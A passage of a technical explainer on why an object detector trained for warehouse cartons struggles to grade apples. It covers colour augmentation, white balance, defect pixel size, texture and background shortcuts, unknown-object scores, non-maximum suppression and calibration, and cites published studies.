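Grey-world white balance assumes that the colours in a picture average to grey, which is a poor assumption for a conveyor full of red apples. Suppose the old lamps are still in place and the average colour of the picture is (150, 110, 70). Grey world multiplies the channels by 0.73, 1.0 and 1.57, which brings all three averages to 110. The apple pixel becomes (132, 120, 94), with a hue of 41 degrees. The correction moves the hue about twice as far as the bluer lamps did, and a batch of green apples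 would move it to a different value. Current cameras have better methods, but the company can avoid the problem by setting the white balance once, with a grey card under the line's own lamps, and locking it.

Colours are much harder to correct after the camera has processed the picture. Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, explain that cameras apply white balance to the raw values and then adjust contrast, hue and saturation in ways that are not simple multiplications. Scaling the three channels of finished pictures gave inadequate results, so they needed a formula that also included squares and products of the channels. The lamp example above also scales finished values, so it is only an approximation.

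The last step is compression, usually to JPEG, which stores brightness separately from colour, often keeps only one colour sample for every four pixels, and rounds off faint variations. The lost colour resolution hardly matters for a bruise 24 pixels across, because it still gets 12 colour samples across its width, and software will then shrink it to 8 pixels for the network. Heavy rounding is a bigger worry, because a fresh bruise may be only slightly browner than the skin around it.

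### What wrong white balance costs

Afifi and Brown tested six image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, on photographs recoloured to mimic five white-balance settings in two camera styles. Every classifier lost between 10 and 11 percentage points of accuracy. They also processed 518 raw camera files with different settings, which gave more realistic errors. On these, AlexNet, a network from 2012, scored 79.2% with automatic white balance and 73.4% with the varied settings. The researchers had removed obvious failures from the automatic white-balance images.

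The classes in the second test were things like cats and trucks, which a network can recognise by shape. We expect a larger loss where colour defines the class, as it does with ripeness. But these networks are old, and broader training has since made detectors much more robust to other changes in the images.

Results for fruit under real-world lighting are less clear. *Sensing-based Robustness Challenges in Agricultural Robotic Harvesting* (2025) tested a YOLOv8 detector outdoors.

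It found 96.7% of apples in shade and 78.3% in direct sun. For oranges, the rate fell from 86.7% in shade to 35% in sun. But when the researchers added distractions in the background, it found more oranges in sun (88.3%) than in shade (75%), so lighting can't be the whole explanation. The researchers had also tried identifying fruit by colour values alone, much like the 33-degree rule, but they left this method out of the outdoor tests because it was too sensitive to lighting.

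### Recolouring the training images

Developers commonly prepare a detector for such changes with colour augmentation. Each time a training image comes up, software recolours it at random and leaves its label alone. Ultralytics turns this on by default in its YOLO package, with these ranges:

| Setting | Default | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.015 | shifts by up to 5.4 degrees either way |
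| Saturation | 0.7 | multiplies by 0.3 to 1.7 |
| Brightness | 0.4 | multiplies by 0.6 to 1.4 |

If a carton is brown in one copy and nearly grey in the next, and both copies are labelled "carton", the network does best by relying on shape and printing. It learns to ignore colour, which is called colour invariance and is well suited to warehouse work. But augmentation is only safe if the label is still correct for the recoloured image. The software stores hue in steps of two degrees and rounds down, so the apple pixel at 30 degrees can reach 34. We calculate that this happens about one time in eight, and the image is still labelled "ripe".

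A hue shift of a few degrees blurs the boundary between ripe and unripe, but a deep red apple stays on the ripe side. The shift should affect bruise detection less than ripeness grading. The software recolours the whole picture in the same way, so a bruise usually remains browner or duller than the skin around it, whereas ripeness depends on the apple's overall colour.

Ultralytics recommends its default augmentation settings as a starting point and advises users to keep colours within the range their cameras produce. It illustrates the value of hue augmentation with a banana that looks yellower in sunlight and greener indoors. A model that only has to find bananas should ignore this difference, but a ripeness grader may need it to tell ripe fruit from unripe.

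The same setting can also have different effects in different versions. According to a comment in Ultralytics' code, releases up to 8.3.78 multiplied the hue instead of shifting it. At a setting of 0.015, this changed a pixel with a hue of 30 degrees by less than half a degree before rounding. A company that upgrades from one of those releases and retrains with the same settings therefore gets much stronger hue augmentation on red and orange fruit.

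### When the detector loses the colour cue

An experiment with a robot arm demonstrates the harm most clearly. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, trained a model to pick up a red or blue ball on instruction. They compared training with no recolouring, with recolouring that included every hue, and with recolouring that changed saturation and brightness but not hue. They also trained the model on a task with a single ball, where colour didn't matter. The table shows how often the arm succeeded.

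| Training | Red or blue ball, normal light | Red or blue ball, coloured light | Single ball, coloured light |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recolouring | 78.8% | 21.3% | 0% |
| All hues | 48.8% | 37.5% | 67.5% |
| Hue fixed | 95.0% | 88.8% | 67.5% |

After training on all hues, the arm did about as well as a coin toss at choosing a ball in normal light, and about nine in ten of its failures involved the wrong colour. But the same training raised its success rate with a single ball under coloured light from zero to 67.5%, so testing only that task would have made the augmentation look successful.

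When training varied saturation widely but kept hue fixed, the arm could even tell red from pink in 82.5% of trials. Presumably this worked because recolouring affects both balls together and leaves one paler than the other, which is encouraging for detecting bruises. The results for a second model were much less clear, because it often chose the wrong ball even without recolouring and its three versions scored between 40% and 51%, too close to separate with 80 trials each. The hue range also covered the entire colour wheel, more than 30 times YOLO's default, so the experiment shows what extreme augmentation can do rather than the effect of the default.

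Zini and colleagues found a similar conflict in image classifiers. They first trained networks without labels to give the same internal description to two altered copies of a picture, then fitted a simple classifier on top. On pictures of flowers 32 pixels across, accuracy was 30.0% with ordinary colour augmentation, 36.5% with none and 42.8% with their version, which imitates the colours of different lamps. On everyday objects, ordinary augmentation was best, at 59.9% against 47.3% for the lamp version. Much of the lost accuracy on flowers came from turning some pictures grey, and without that step ordinary augmentation scored 37.0%.

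On larger pictures, 224 pixels across, the advantage for flowers disappeared, and ordinary augmentation was slightly ahead on VegFru, a collection of fruit and vegetable pictures, with 67.6% against 65.8%. Zini and colleagues suggest that shape and texture are informative enough at that size. However, the task in VegFru is to identify the kind of produce, and shape helps much more with that than with judging ripeness. Colour still helped, because combining the two networks raised the VegFru score to 74.7%, compared with 70.6% for combining two networks trained with ordinary augmentation.

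Average accuracy can easily hide this kind of loss. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) mainly examines random cropping, which raises average accuracy on ImageNet but had appeared to lower accuracy on some classes by as much as 20 points. Poor labels explained part of that apparent drop. When every plausible label for a picture was accepted, the average loss on the 50 worst-hit classes shrank from 5 points to 1. The remaining losses included confusions between closely related classes. The paper reports that its findings also hold for colour augmentation.

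A tightly cropped car can look like a picture of a wheel, so the network learns to answer "car" when it is shown a wheel. The wheel class loses accuracy, but the remedy is to crop cars less. Similarly, on the packing line, training on ripe apples that augmentation has recoloured past 33 degrees would lead a grader to call some unripe apples ripe. The company would see the errors on unripe fruit but would need to recolour ripe fruit less to fix them.

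### The case for keeping it

Turning augmentation off would leave the detector vulnerable to the next change of lamps. In one of Afifi and Brown's tests, on small pictures in 100 classes, random changes to hue, saturation and brightness lowered AlexNet's accuracy on normal pictures from 76.8% to 72.2% but raised it on pictures with wrong white balance from 52.6% to 61.3%. Augmentation that imitated real white-balance errors did better on both, with 73.5% and 67.0%, though it had an advantage on the pictures with wrong white balance because the same method produced them. It still did better on pictures from raw camera files, where it had no such advantage, and there neither kind of augmentation lowered accuracy by more than 0.2 points when the white balance was correct.

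Augmentation that mimics lamp light also helped with produce. When Zini and colleagues relit the VegFru test pictures, their network's accuracy barely changed between 4,000 and 14,000 kelvin, while the accuracy of the network trained with ordinary augmentation fell as the light moved away from white. Here too, they relit the test pictures with the same method they had used in training.

The best evidence for stronger hue augmentation on a ripeness task comes from a study of greenhouse tomatoes. *YOLO26-RipeLoc Lite* (Singh, Alirezaee and colleagues, 2026) raised the hue setting from 0.015 to 0.042, or about 15 degrees either way, and also adjusted saturation and brightness. mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 rose from 90.75 to 92.77 and recall rose from 86.4% to 90.3%, but precision fell from 90.9% to 88.6%.

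This gain doesn't necessarily contradict the worry about ripeness, because the classes were unusually far apart. Singh and colleagues counted tomatoes at colour stages 5 and 6 as ripe and those at stages 1 to 3 as unripe, leaving out stage 4, where confusion is most likely. Pure red and pure green are also 120 degrees apart in hue, which leaves plenty of room for a 15-degree shift. A company with a boundary at 33 degrees and many apples near it has much less room. The test pictures came from the same greenhouse as the training pictures, so the gain also doesn't show how well the detector would work under new lamps.

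*CLASP* (2026), which describes a blueberry-picking robot, kept hue augmentation at 0.015 because colour indicates ripeness, and set saturation and brightness augmentation to 0.5 to cover the changing light of a harvesting session. *CAppleNet* (2026) reports mixed results from raising saturation augmentation to 0.9 and brightness augmentation to 0.6 in a detector that finds the stem and calyx ends of apples.

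If the company uses separate models for finding apples and grading them, it can recolour the finder's training images freely and keep the hues in the grader's images close to what its own lamps and cameras produce. A more ambitious option is to change the network itself. *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that retains colour information because its internal features change predictably with hue, saturation and brightness. It did better than conventional networks on tasks such as fine-grained classification.

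### What a colour camera cannot record

Training can't recover information that never reached the sensor. If two apples reflect visible light in the same way, a colour camera records the same red, green and blue values for both under the same lighting, even if they differ inside. An ordinary colour camera therefore can't show browning around the core or measure sugar directly. It can also miss fresh bruises, which take time to darken and may be hard to see through deep red skin.

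Near-infrared light, with wavelengths just beyond red, can help with some of these problems. Skin pigments absorb little of it, so more of the light enters the flesh and scatters back out. In a bruise, broken cells leak liquid into the air gaps between cells, which reduces the scattering and tends to make the bruise look darker. Ordinary colour cameras usually have a filter that blocks near-infrared light, and white LEDs emit very little of it, so purpose-built graders need suitable sensors and lamps. The company couldn't feed the extra channel to its warehouse detector without changing the first layer, which takes three numbers per pixel. Near-infrared readings can also shift when the lamp or sensor changes.

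Some graders use near-infrared to estimate flavour. *The science behind blueberries* (Gutiérrez, 2026) describes a GP Graders system that uses monochrome, colour and near-infrared images to predict the sweetness of blueberries on the line. Its average error was 1.15 degrees Brix, where one degree is roughly 1% sugar in the juice, and about 77% of predictions were within two degrees. The company's announcement gives no results for the colour images alone, so it is hard to say how much of the accuracy comes from near-infrared.

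## How texture, small defects and background mislead the detector

Software shrinks the picture before it reaches the network, which can erase a defect that the camera recorded. Even if enough of the defect survives, the network may miss it, confuse it with a stem or a shadow, or base its output on the background behind the fruit.

### How many pixels a defect gets

Suppose the company buys a sharper camera for the packing line, with frames 4,096 pixels wide, and the belt is 1.2 metres across. At about 3.4 pixels per millimetre, a spot of rot 4 mm across is about 14 pixels wide. Software then shrinks the frame to 640 pixels wide, which leaves the spot about 2 pixels wide. That is roughly a quarter of the width of a cell in YOLO26's finest, 8-pixel grid, and the spot fills about 6% of the cell's area. The old camera would have done almost as well, because the network gets 640 pixels across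 the belt either way.

Graders care about spots this small. *Grading detection of "Red Fuji" apple in Luochuan* found no clear definition of a defect in the Chinese national standard, so its researchers used market research and their own judgement to set 3 mm as the smallest defect that counts on an apple 70 mm across. A defect that size covers (3 ÷ 70)², or 0.18%, of the apple's area in the picture and is less than 2 pixels across on the company's shrunken frame.

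Shrinking the image also weakens contrast. If the software averages pixels, each pixel in the smaller image combines about 41 from the original. A puncture 1 mm across covers about 9 of those, so its contrast falls to roughly a fifth of its original value.

Losing small details when the image is shrunk does not matter for detecting cartons. A carton 400 mm wide is still 213 pixels wide after shrinking, and a 4 mm mark does not change whether it is a carton. The smaller input made the warehouse detector faster with almost no loss of accuracy, so the staff there had no reason to notice the missing detail.

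Fine detail seems to matter in other grading tasks too. *Smart Image-Based Deep Learning System for Automated Quality Grading of Phalaenopsis Seedlings* reports that a model for orchid seedlings found 77% of cases of yellowing lower leaves, but only 44% of disease and 20% of insect damage. The researchers attribute the misses partly to the small size of the symptoms. More than a third of the side views that the model classed as flawless showed a problem.

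### Tiles and crops

One way to keep the detail is to cut the full-size frame into tiles of 640 by 640 pixels and run the detector on each. If the company's frame is 2,160 pixels high, it needs 28 tiles, in seven columns and four rows. The tiles overlap by at least 64 pixels so that a small spot on a boundary appears whole in one of them. The small YOLO model in *CAppleNet* took about 7 milliseconds per 640-pixel picture on a laptop graphics processor. At that speed, processing 28 tiles one after another would take about 0.2 seconds.

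That may be fast enough. The frame covers 0.63 metres of belt, so at one metre per second the line could photograph each stretch about three times. But an 80 mm apple is 273 pixels wide at full size, and many apples would be split between tiles. For every apple to appear whole in at least one tile, the company would need 66 tiles.

Cropping takes less computation than tiling. The manager's old detector can find apples in the shrunken frame, where each is still 43 pixels wide, and software can then cut each one out of the full-size frame for a separate grader. Thirty such crops contain about 2.2 million pixels, against 11.5 million for 28 tiles. The old detector would then be useful on the packing line, although any apple it missed would go uninspected.

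Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe a similar trade-off between detail and speed in *External defect detection of Orah mandarin based on a non-brightness correction algorithm*. Their method, which doesn't use a neural network, slides a window over a picture of one mandarin and sets a separate defect threshold at each position. Smaller windows were more accurate but slower, and larger ones missed small defects. The researchers chose windows 100 pixels wide on a 400-pixel picture, and processing took 85.3 milliseconds per fruit.

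More pixels don't always help, however. *CAppleNet* reports that the score for finding the stem cavity (the hollow around the stem) fell from 85.3 to 79.0 mAP when the input size was raised from 640 to 768 pixels. The pictures contained roughly one apple each, so the hollow probably had enough pixels already. There were only 151 test pictures, so some of the drop could also be chance.

### What "fruit" labels leave in the network

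If the defect does reach the network, the detector can find it only if at least one of the network's features records it. For example, a backbone might describe each apple with just two numbers, (3, 1) for a sound apple and (3, 3) for a bruised one. The head multiplies these numbers by weights and adds the results. With weights of (1, 0), both apples correctly get a "fruit" score of 3. A new head with weights of (0, 1) would score the sound apple 1 and the bruised one 3, so the company could detect bruises without changing the backbone.

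But a backbone that gave (3, 1) for both apples would have done equally well in training, and no new head could then tell them apart. Training on labels that ignore surface condition could produce either backbone. In practice, some information about surface condition probably survives, because filters that separate an apple from cardboard also respond to marks on its skin. The company can check by freezing the backbone and training a small classifier on its features, using labelled examples of sound and bruised apples.

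The middle layers of a network may be the best place to look for information about texture and other surface properties. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, paired individual units in four kinds of network with simple measures of edges, texture and other visual properties. On average, 40.2% of these pairings also held on new images in middle layers, compared with 12.0% in deep layers. The networks classified crops, weeds and plant diseases from small image patches. Their deep layers may hold surface information in a form that simple measures miss.

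### The argument over texture

Researchers disagree about how much ordinary image networks rely on texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. People and ImageNet-trained networks assigned each picture to one of 16 classes. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network.

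Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet pictures in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. After training on these, ResNet-50 classified by shape 81% of the time. A version trained on both the original and repainted pictures, then fine-tuned on the originals, raised Faster R-CNN's score on a set of everyday photographs from 70.7 to 75.1 mAP when used as its backbone. The researchers note that shape is useful for detection because the boxes follow an object's outline.

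A bruise usually leaves the apple's outline unchanged. Repainting the apple in a training image could erase the bruise but keep the label "bruised", so repainting would be a poor way to train a grader.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original conclusion. They point out that the elephant skin also contained colour and small contours, and covered the background as well as the cat. People answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have steered them towards shape. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) supports the point about the background. The researchers whitened the background and then gradually restored it, and ResNet-50's preference for texture rose as they did so.

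Burgert and colleagues took 800 ordinary pictures and weakened one cue at a time. They smoothed texture with a filter that preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting to greyscale. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

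| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images and text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50's performance fell far more when shuffling pieces of the image disrupted local shapes than when a filter smoothed the texture. But the two tests aren't entirely comparable. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a typical setting of the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, while shuffling adds artificial edges wherever two pieces meet. They acknowledge that no filter isolates a cue perfectly.

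The two experiments also measure different things. A network may rely on texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still recognize objects without texture when their shape is intact.

Scab often has small dark patches with fairly distinct edges, so a backbone that relies on local shape might detect it well if the patches cover enough pixels. A faint bruise with no clear edge would be harder. If the backbone relies more on texture, as Geirhos and colleagues argue, it may have more useful features for the bruise, but it would still need labelled examples to link those features to damage. Neither team tested damaged fruit, and Burgert and colleagues found that the features networks rely on vary with the task. Networks for aerial images depended more on texture, and those for medical images more on colour.

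*Surface-Token-Guided Query Refinement for Weakly Supervised RGB Apple Defect Sensing* (Wang and Musha, 2026) provides more direct evidence that an apple grader can benefit from surface cues that a carton detector would do better to ignore. Wang and Musha added measures of local texture, edges and colour differences to an apple-defect detector and used them to guide where it looked for damage. Its score averaged over IoU thresholds, a strict measure, rose from 25.5 to 31.0.

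### Stems, shadows and russet

The stem end of an apple is a dark hollow, often with rough brown skin around it. The calyx, the dried remains of the flower, is at the other end. Either can look like rot in a colour image, and a detector with no class for them may assign them to the most similar class it has.

Even a detector trained to find stems has trouble with them. The standard version of the *CAppleNet* detector found whole apples almost perfectly under fixed lighting, and 91% of its calyx boxes were correct. It found 96% of stem cavities, but about a third of its stem-cavity boxes were wrong.

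Mistakes often occur near the edge of the fruit, where the skin curves away from the camera. *Apple Grading Based on Multi-Dimensional View Processing and Deep Learning* tested a four-lane machine that turns apples on rollers, and all the stems the machine misidentified were near the edge of the apple in the image. *Real-Time Grading of Defect Apples Using Semantic Segmentation* reports that its models sometimes mistook defects near the edge for background. Li and colleagues describe the opposite error on mandarins, whose edges look darker even under soft light and so resemble defects. Turning the fruit helps because skin at the edge of the fruit in one image can be near the middle in another.

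When damage is rare, even a small rate of confusion can produce as many false alarms as there are damaged apples. In the lot of 4,000 apples with 40 bruised ones, suppose the stem or calyx shows in half of the pictures and the detector labels it as rot 2% of the time. That produces about 40 false alarms.

The company could label stems and calyxes as separate classes, so the network learns to distinguish them from rot. Li and colleagues instead use a rule that treats a suspected defect as a stem if its roundness and hue match those of a stem. This rule could also discard a round spot of rot with a similar hue.

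Shadows and glare make bruises harder to detect. A shadow darkens the red, green and blue values by roughly the same factor, so it changes hue less than a brown bruise does, but the difference may be slight when the bruise is fresh. Glare can hide a bruise completely. When an apple turns under a fixed lamp, a bruise moves with the skin while a highlight stays in roughly the same place, so several frames are more informative than one.

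Russeting is natural, corky brown skin, and a rough patch of it can resemble scab. TOMRA's glossary of apple damage lists russet at the stem as a blemish but scab (under the name "black spot") as a defect. Some apple varieties are russeted nearly all over, so a rule learned on a smooth variety could reject good fruit. Published counts of this confusion seem scarce.

Wang and Musha tested their detector on 200 pictures of defective apples. It located about 237 of 318 damaged areas, or 74.5%, and scored 54.6 mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. In the failures they show, it largely missed a faint bruise, marked too large an area for a patch of rot, and found only part of a scattered group of scab spots.

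The task is difficult partly because it is hard to decide where the damage ends. When two people marked the same 40 pictures, the average IoU of their boxes was only 0.59, with an area scored as zero if only one of them had marked it. The 200 pictures included no sound apples, so the company can't use these figures to estimate how often the detector would flag a healthy stem as damage.

### Learning the background instead of the fruit

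Suppose the company photographs undamaged apples on the line's black rollers and damaged ones on a grey table. A network could learn to tell them apart by the colour of the surface, and it would get a perfect score on test pictures taken in the same two places. On the line, where every apple sits on black rollers, it would accept all of them. This is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that matches the right label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task.

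The best-known farming example is PlantVillage, a collection of 54,305 pictures of single leaves in 38 classes of crop and disease. Networks routinely scored above 98% on it. Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, kept only eight pixels from each picture, at the four corners and the middles of the four sides. A simple model trained on those pixels classified 49.0% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 2.6% for random guessing. On pictures of handwritten digits with uniform backgrounds, the same method scored 11.7%, close to the 10% from guessing.

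Noyan argues that cutting out the background doesn't solve the problem, because the camera, light and focus also affect how the leaf looks. To show this, Noyan trained models on a single number, the blurriness of each picture. Accuracy was 11.7% for whole pictures and 10.0% for leaves alone. The largest class makes up about a tenth of PlantVillage, so a model that always chose it would score about 10%. This makes the blurriness results weaker evidence than they look, but it can't explain the 49% accuracy.

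Noyan's eight-pixel test shows that the background contains clues to the label, but not that a network trained on whole pictures uses them. Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei tested this more directly in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0* (2026), using a 15-class version of PlantVillage. They trained a network partly on leaves with the background removed or replaced by random noise, then gave it three versions of the test pictures. It scored 98.97% on the originals, 96.62% on leaves alone and 23.58% on backgrounds alone.

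Always choosing the largest class would give about 15.5%, so the background result is less striking than a comparison with random guessing (6.7%) suggests. Molhi and colleagues also separated leaf from background by colour, so brown, diseased parts of a leaf may have ended up in the background pictures. Their high score on leaves alone is good news, but they don't give the same three scores for the network before the special training, so it's unclear how much that training helped.

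Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, looked for this problem in eight plant datasets. They trained four kinds of network on whole images, then tested them on 20-pixel-wide patches from the corners and centre. The table shows average accuracy on five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Whole pictures | Small patches | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
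| WeedCrop | 92.2% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| OpenSprayer | 93.4% | 70.2% | 50.0% |
| DeepWeeds | 68.1% | 51.7% | 11.1% |
| PlantVillage, 15 classes | 87.5% | 12.9% | 6.7% |
| PlantDoc | 44.0% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

Unequal class sizes explain much of this. Just over half of the pictures in DeepWeeds contain none of its target weeds, so a network that always predicted "none" would score about 52%. When Dalal and colleagues tested equal numbers from each class, accuracy on DeepWeeds patches fell to about chance, as it did for two of the four networks on WeedCrop. Accuracy on OpenSprayer stayed well above chance, which suggests that those networks do use the background, although some patches may include part of a plant. The low PlantVillage score doesn't rule out background use. A 20-pixel patch stretched to fill the input looks nothing like the training pictures, so a network could use the background in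 a whole picture and still fail on the patch.

*Quantifying the reliability gap in cross-domain plant disease classification* reports that accuracy fell by 67.7 points, to about 32%, when a network trained on PlantVillage was tested on the outdoor pictures in PlantDoc. The paper links the drop to background and lighting cues. But PlantDoc is also harder. Networks that Dalal and colleagues trained on PlantDoc itself averaged only 44.0%, so background shortcuts probably account for only part of the drop.

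Detectors can also learn shortcuts, even though they have to draw a box around what they find. *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026) examines a detector that performed best on mosaic virus, the class with the fewest examples. The boxes for that class were about ten times larger than the others, so the researchers suspected that the detector was using something besides symptoms. They ran it on pictures of cassava, maize and tomato, which can't have grape diseases, so every detection was a false alarm. They concluded that box size affects the shortcut but doesn't cause it. The training set also contained almost no healthy plants, so the detector had hardly any examples of plants it shouldn't flag.

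The company could adapt this test by running its bruise detector on empty rollers or plastic apples. Some false alarms on the plastic apples would only mean that plastic looks different from the training images, but frequent false alarms on empty rollers would suggest that the detector is responding to the background.

Networks can also learn shortcuts from apple pictures. Wang and Musha used Healthy-Defective Fruits, a public collection that sorts pictures into fresh, bruised, rotten and scabbed. Rotten apples had an average colour saturation of 0.667 in a sample of its computer-generated pictures, compared with 0.306 in real pictures. They note that you can't tell from such labels whether a network has responded to the damage, the background, the lighting or some trace of how the picture was made. Park and colleagues trained the defect classifier for their conveyor system on a dataset of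 the same name, so the same doubt applies to their classifier.

A box drawn tightly around a bruise gives some protection against reliance on the background, because a detector that used only the background could not easily locate the bruise. A "reject" box around the whole apple gives much less protection, because it would be in the same place if the apple were sound.

Noyan advises avoiding the problem when collecting the pictures, by keeping irrelevant conditions constant or varying them at random. For the company, that means photographing sound and damaged apples on the same rollers, in mixed order and under the same lamps. It should also take a few damaged apples it has already photographed on the table and put them back on the rollers. If the detector stops flagging them there, it has probably learned to recognise the table.

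## What confidence scores mean on unfamiliar fruit

A detector can give an object from outside its class list a score of 0.96, so an operator on the packing line can't rely on the score to judge how familiar the object is to the detector. If the detector misses an object, the operator sees no box and no score.

### Forced classes and silent misses

Suppose a round stone from the orchard comes down the line among the apples. The warehouse detector can make either of two mistakes, and neither triggers an alarm. If the stone's "fruit" score is above the threshold, the detector draws a box labelled "fruit" around it. If the stone's scores for carton, crate and fruit are all below the threshold, the detector draws no box, as it would for an empty stretch of conveyor.

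Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, measured how often each happens. They trained YOLOv8 on 20 everyday classes and tested it on objects outside those classes. "Near" objects resembled a known class, as a fox resembles a dog, and "far" ones did not. For a third group, even less similar, they used a version trained on road scenes. A simple filter flagged a box as unknown if it scored lower than 95% of boxes on known objects. The last column of the table is the remainder.

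| Unknown objects | Given a known class | Flagged as unknown | No matching box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 32.3% | 11.0% | 56.7% |
| Far | 18.7% | 5.7% | 75.6% |
| Farther (road-scene detector) | 4.6% | 1.0% | 94.4% |

Objects that looked like a known class were often labeled as that class, while less similar objects mostly got no box. A bruised apple is much closer to "fruit" than a fox is to "dog", so the warehouse detector will probably label nearly all bruised apples "fruit". A stone or a lost glove is more likely to get no box. If the line removes only what the detector flags, the apples, stones and gloves will all stay on it.

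Training helps explain the misses. People who label images draw boxes around only the listed classes, and training usually treats everything else as background. *Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background* (2025) points out that this suppresses detections of new kinds of object. In an experiment reported in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (2020), researchers withheld a random 10% of the labels. The detection rate for the unlabelled objects dipped immediately after the network trained on the images containing them. It still rose over the first five passes through the data, because the network also learned from labelled objects of the same classes. A detector can't learn to find stones this way if no stones are labelled.

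In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) took detectors that could already find many everyday objects and fine-tuned them on a narrow list of classes. They then measured what share of everyday objects outside that list the detector's 300 top-ranked regions still covered. For OWLv2, coverage fell from 98% to 78% at an IoU of 0.5, and from 90% to 38% at 0.7. Its average precision on those objects fell from 55.6 to 7.2, so it still placed a region on most of them but could rarely name them. Suppression of these objects as background explained only a minority of the lost coverage. At an IoU of 0.5, most of the loss occurred because the right region still existed but no longer ranked in the top 300.

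An ordinary test set can't measure this loss because it contains only objects on the list. Bui and colleagues compared two ways of fine-tuning that gave the same accuracy on the new classes but differed by 11 points in coverage of other objects. If the company fine-tunes its detector on bruised apples, the detector could get worse at drawing boxes around stones even as its results improve on every apple test.

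### Why an unfamiliar object can score highly

Take again the backbone that describes a sound apple as (3, 1), with a "fruit" score that uses only the first number, z. A standard function converts z to a value between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose that every apple in training had a first feature between 2 and 4 and a second between 0 and 3. The apple scores 0.95. The stone's features are (6, 9), outside both ranges, yet it scores 0.998, higher than any apple.

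The confidence score depends on which side of a boundary an object's features fall and how far they are from it. Training sets that boundary to separate fruit from cartons, crates and background in the training pictures, but it does little to control the score for objects whose features are very different from any in those pictures.

Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, show a giraffe that a detector labelled "horse" with a confidence of 0.96. They also tried to filter out unknown objects by confidence score, but a cut-off that kept 95% of the boxes on known objects also kept 72% to 81% of the boxes on unknown objects. These figures leave out objects that the detector did not box.

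### Fruit lost in a pile

A detector can also find a fruit and then lose it, because non-maximum suppression may delete its box as a duplicate of a neighbour's. Two boxes of the same size, offset sideways by a fraction f of their width, have an IoU of (1 − f) ÷ (1 + f). If one apple in a deep crate lies a quarter of a width to the side of another beneath it, the IoU is 0.75 ÷ 1.25 = 0.6, and a limit of 0.5 deletes one of the boxes. The deleted box is probably the one around the more hidden or unusual-looking fruit, since such fruit tends to score lower.

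*Deep Fruit Detection in Orchards* (2016) estimated this effect for mangoes on trees. Recall rose from 87.1% to 90.9% when one box could count for a whole cluster, so tight clusters accounted for nearly four percentage points of missed fruit. Suppression can also fail on a single object. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) describes cases in which it deletes a well-placed box because a badly placed one has a higher score, and the object then counts as missed.

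Soft-NMS lowers the score of an overlapping box instead of deleting it. *A Multi-Strategy Framework for Enhancing Shatian Pomelo Detection in Real-World Orchards* (2025) uses it for dense fruit, multiplying the score by e^(−IoU² ÷ σ), where σ is a setting. With σ at 0.5 and an IoU of 0.6, a score of 0.8 falls to 0.39, so a confidence threshold of 0.5 still removes the box. YOLO26's default mode avoids this problem by skipping suppression, but it can still miss a mostly hidden apple.

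### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often its boxes are right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection across domains, gives the example of predictions with a score of 0.8 that are correct about 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the boxes into bins by score and calculate

ECE = sum over bins of (share of boxes in the bin) × |precision in the bin − average score in the bin|

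Suppose 100 boxes have an average score of 0.9 and 60 of them are correct, while 300 boxes have an average score of 0.2 and 60 are correct. The ECE is only 7.5% (0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0), even though the boxes that the line would act on are wrong 40% of the time, when their scores suggest 10%. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that ECE has a drawback for detectors because they produce many boxes with scores near zero. It adds that missed objects need separate treatment because they have no confidence score.

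Good calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful. If 5% of apples are defective, a detector could label every apple "defective" with a score of 0.05. Its expected calibration error (ECE) would be zero, but no one could use its scores to decide which apples to remove.

mAP has the opposite weakness: it depends on the order of the scores but not their values. The bruise detector in the six-box example had an average precision of about 69. If an update halved all its scores, the order would stay the same and so would the 69. But the highest score would fall from 0.95 to 0.475, and a line with its threshold at 0.5 would stop flagging apples altogether.

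Carion and colleagues argue in their SAM 3 paper that because average precision ignores calibration, models can be difficult to use in practice. On their benchmark they therefore counted only predictions with a confidence above 0.5, as a user with a fixed threshold would. This penalises a model whose correct boxes score 0.4, but it checks calibration only at that threshold. A model whose boxes at 0.6 were right 95% of the time would not be penalised for underconfidence.

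### Calibration after a shift

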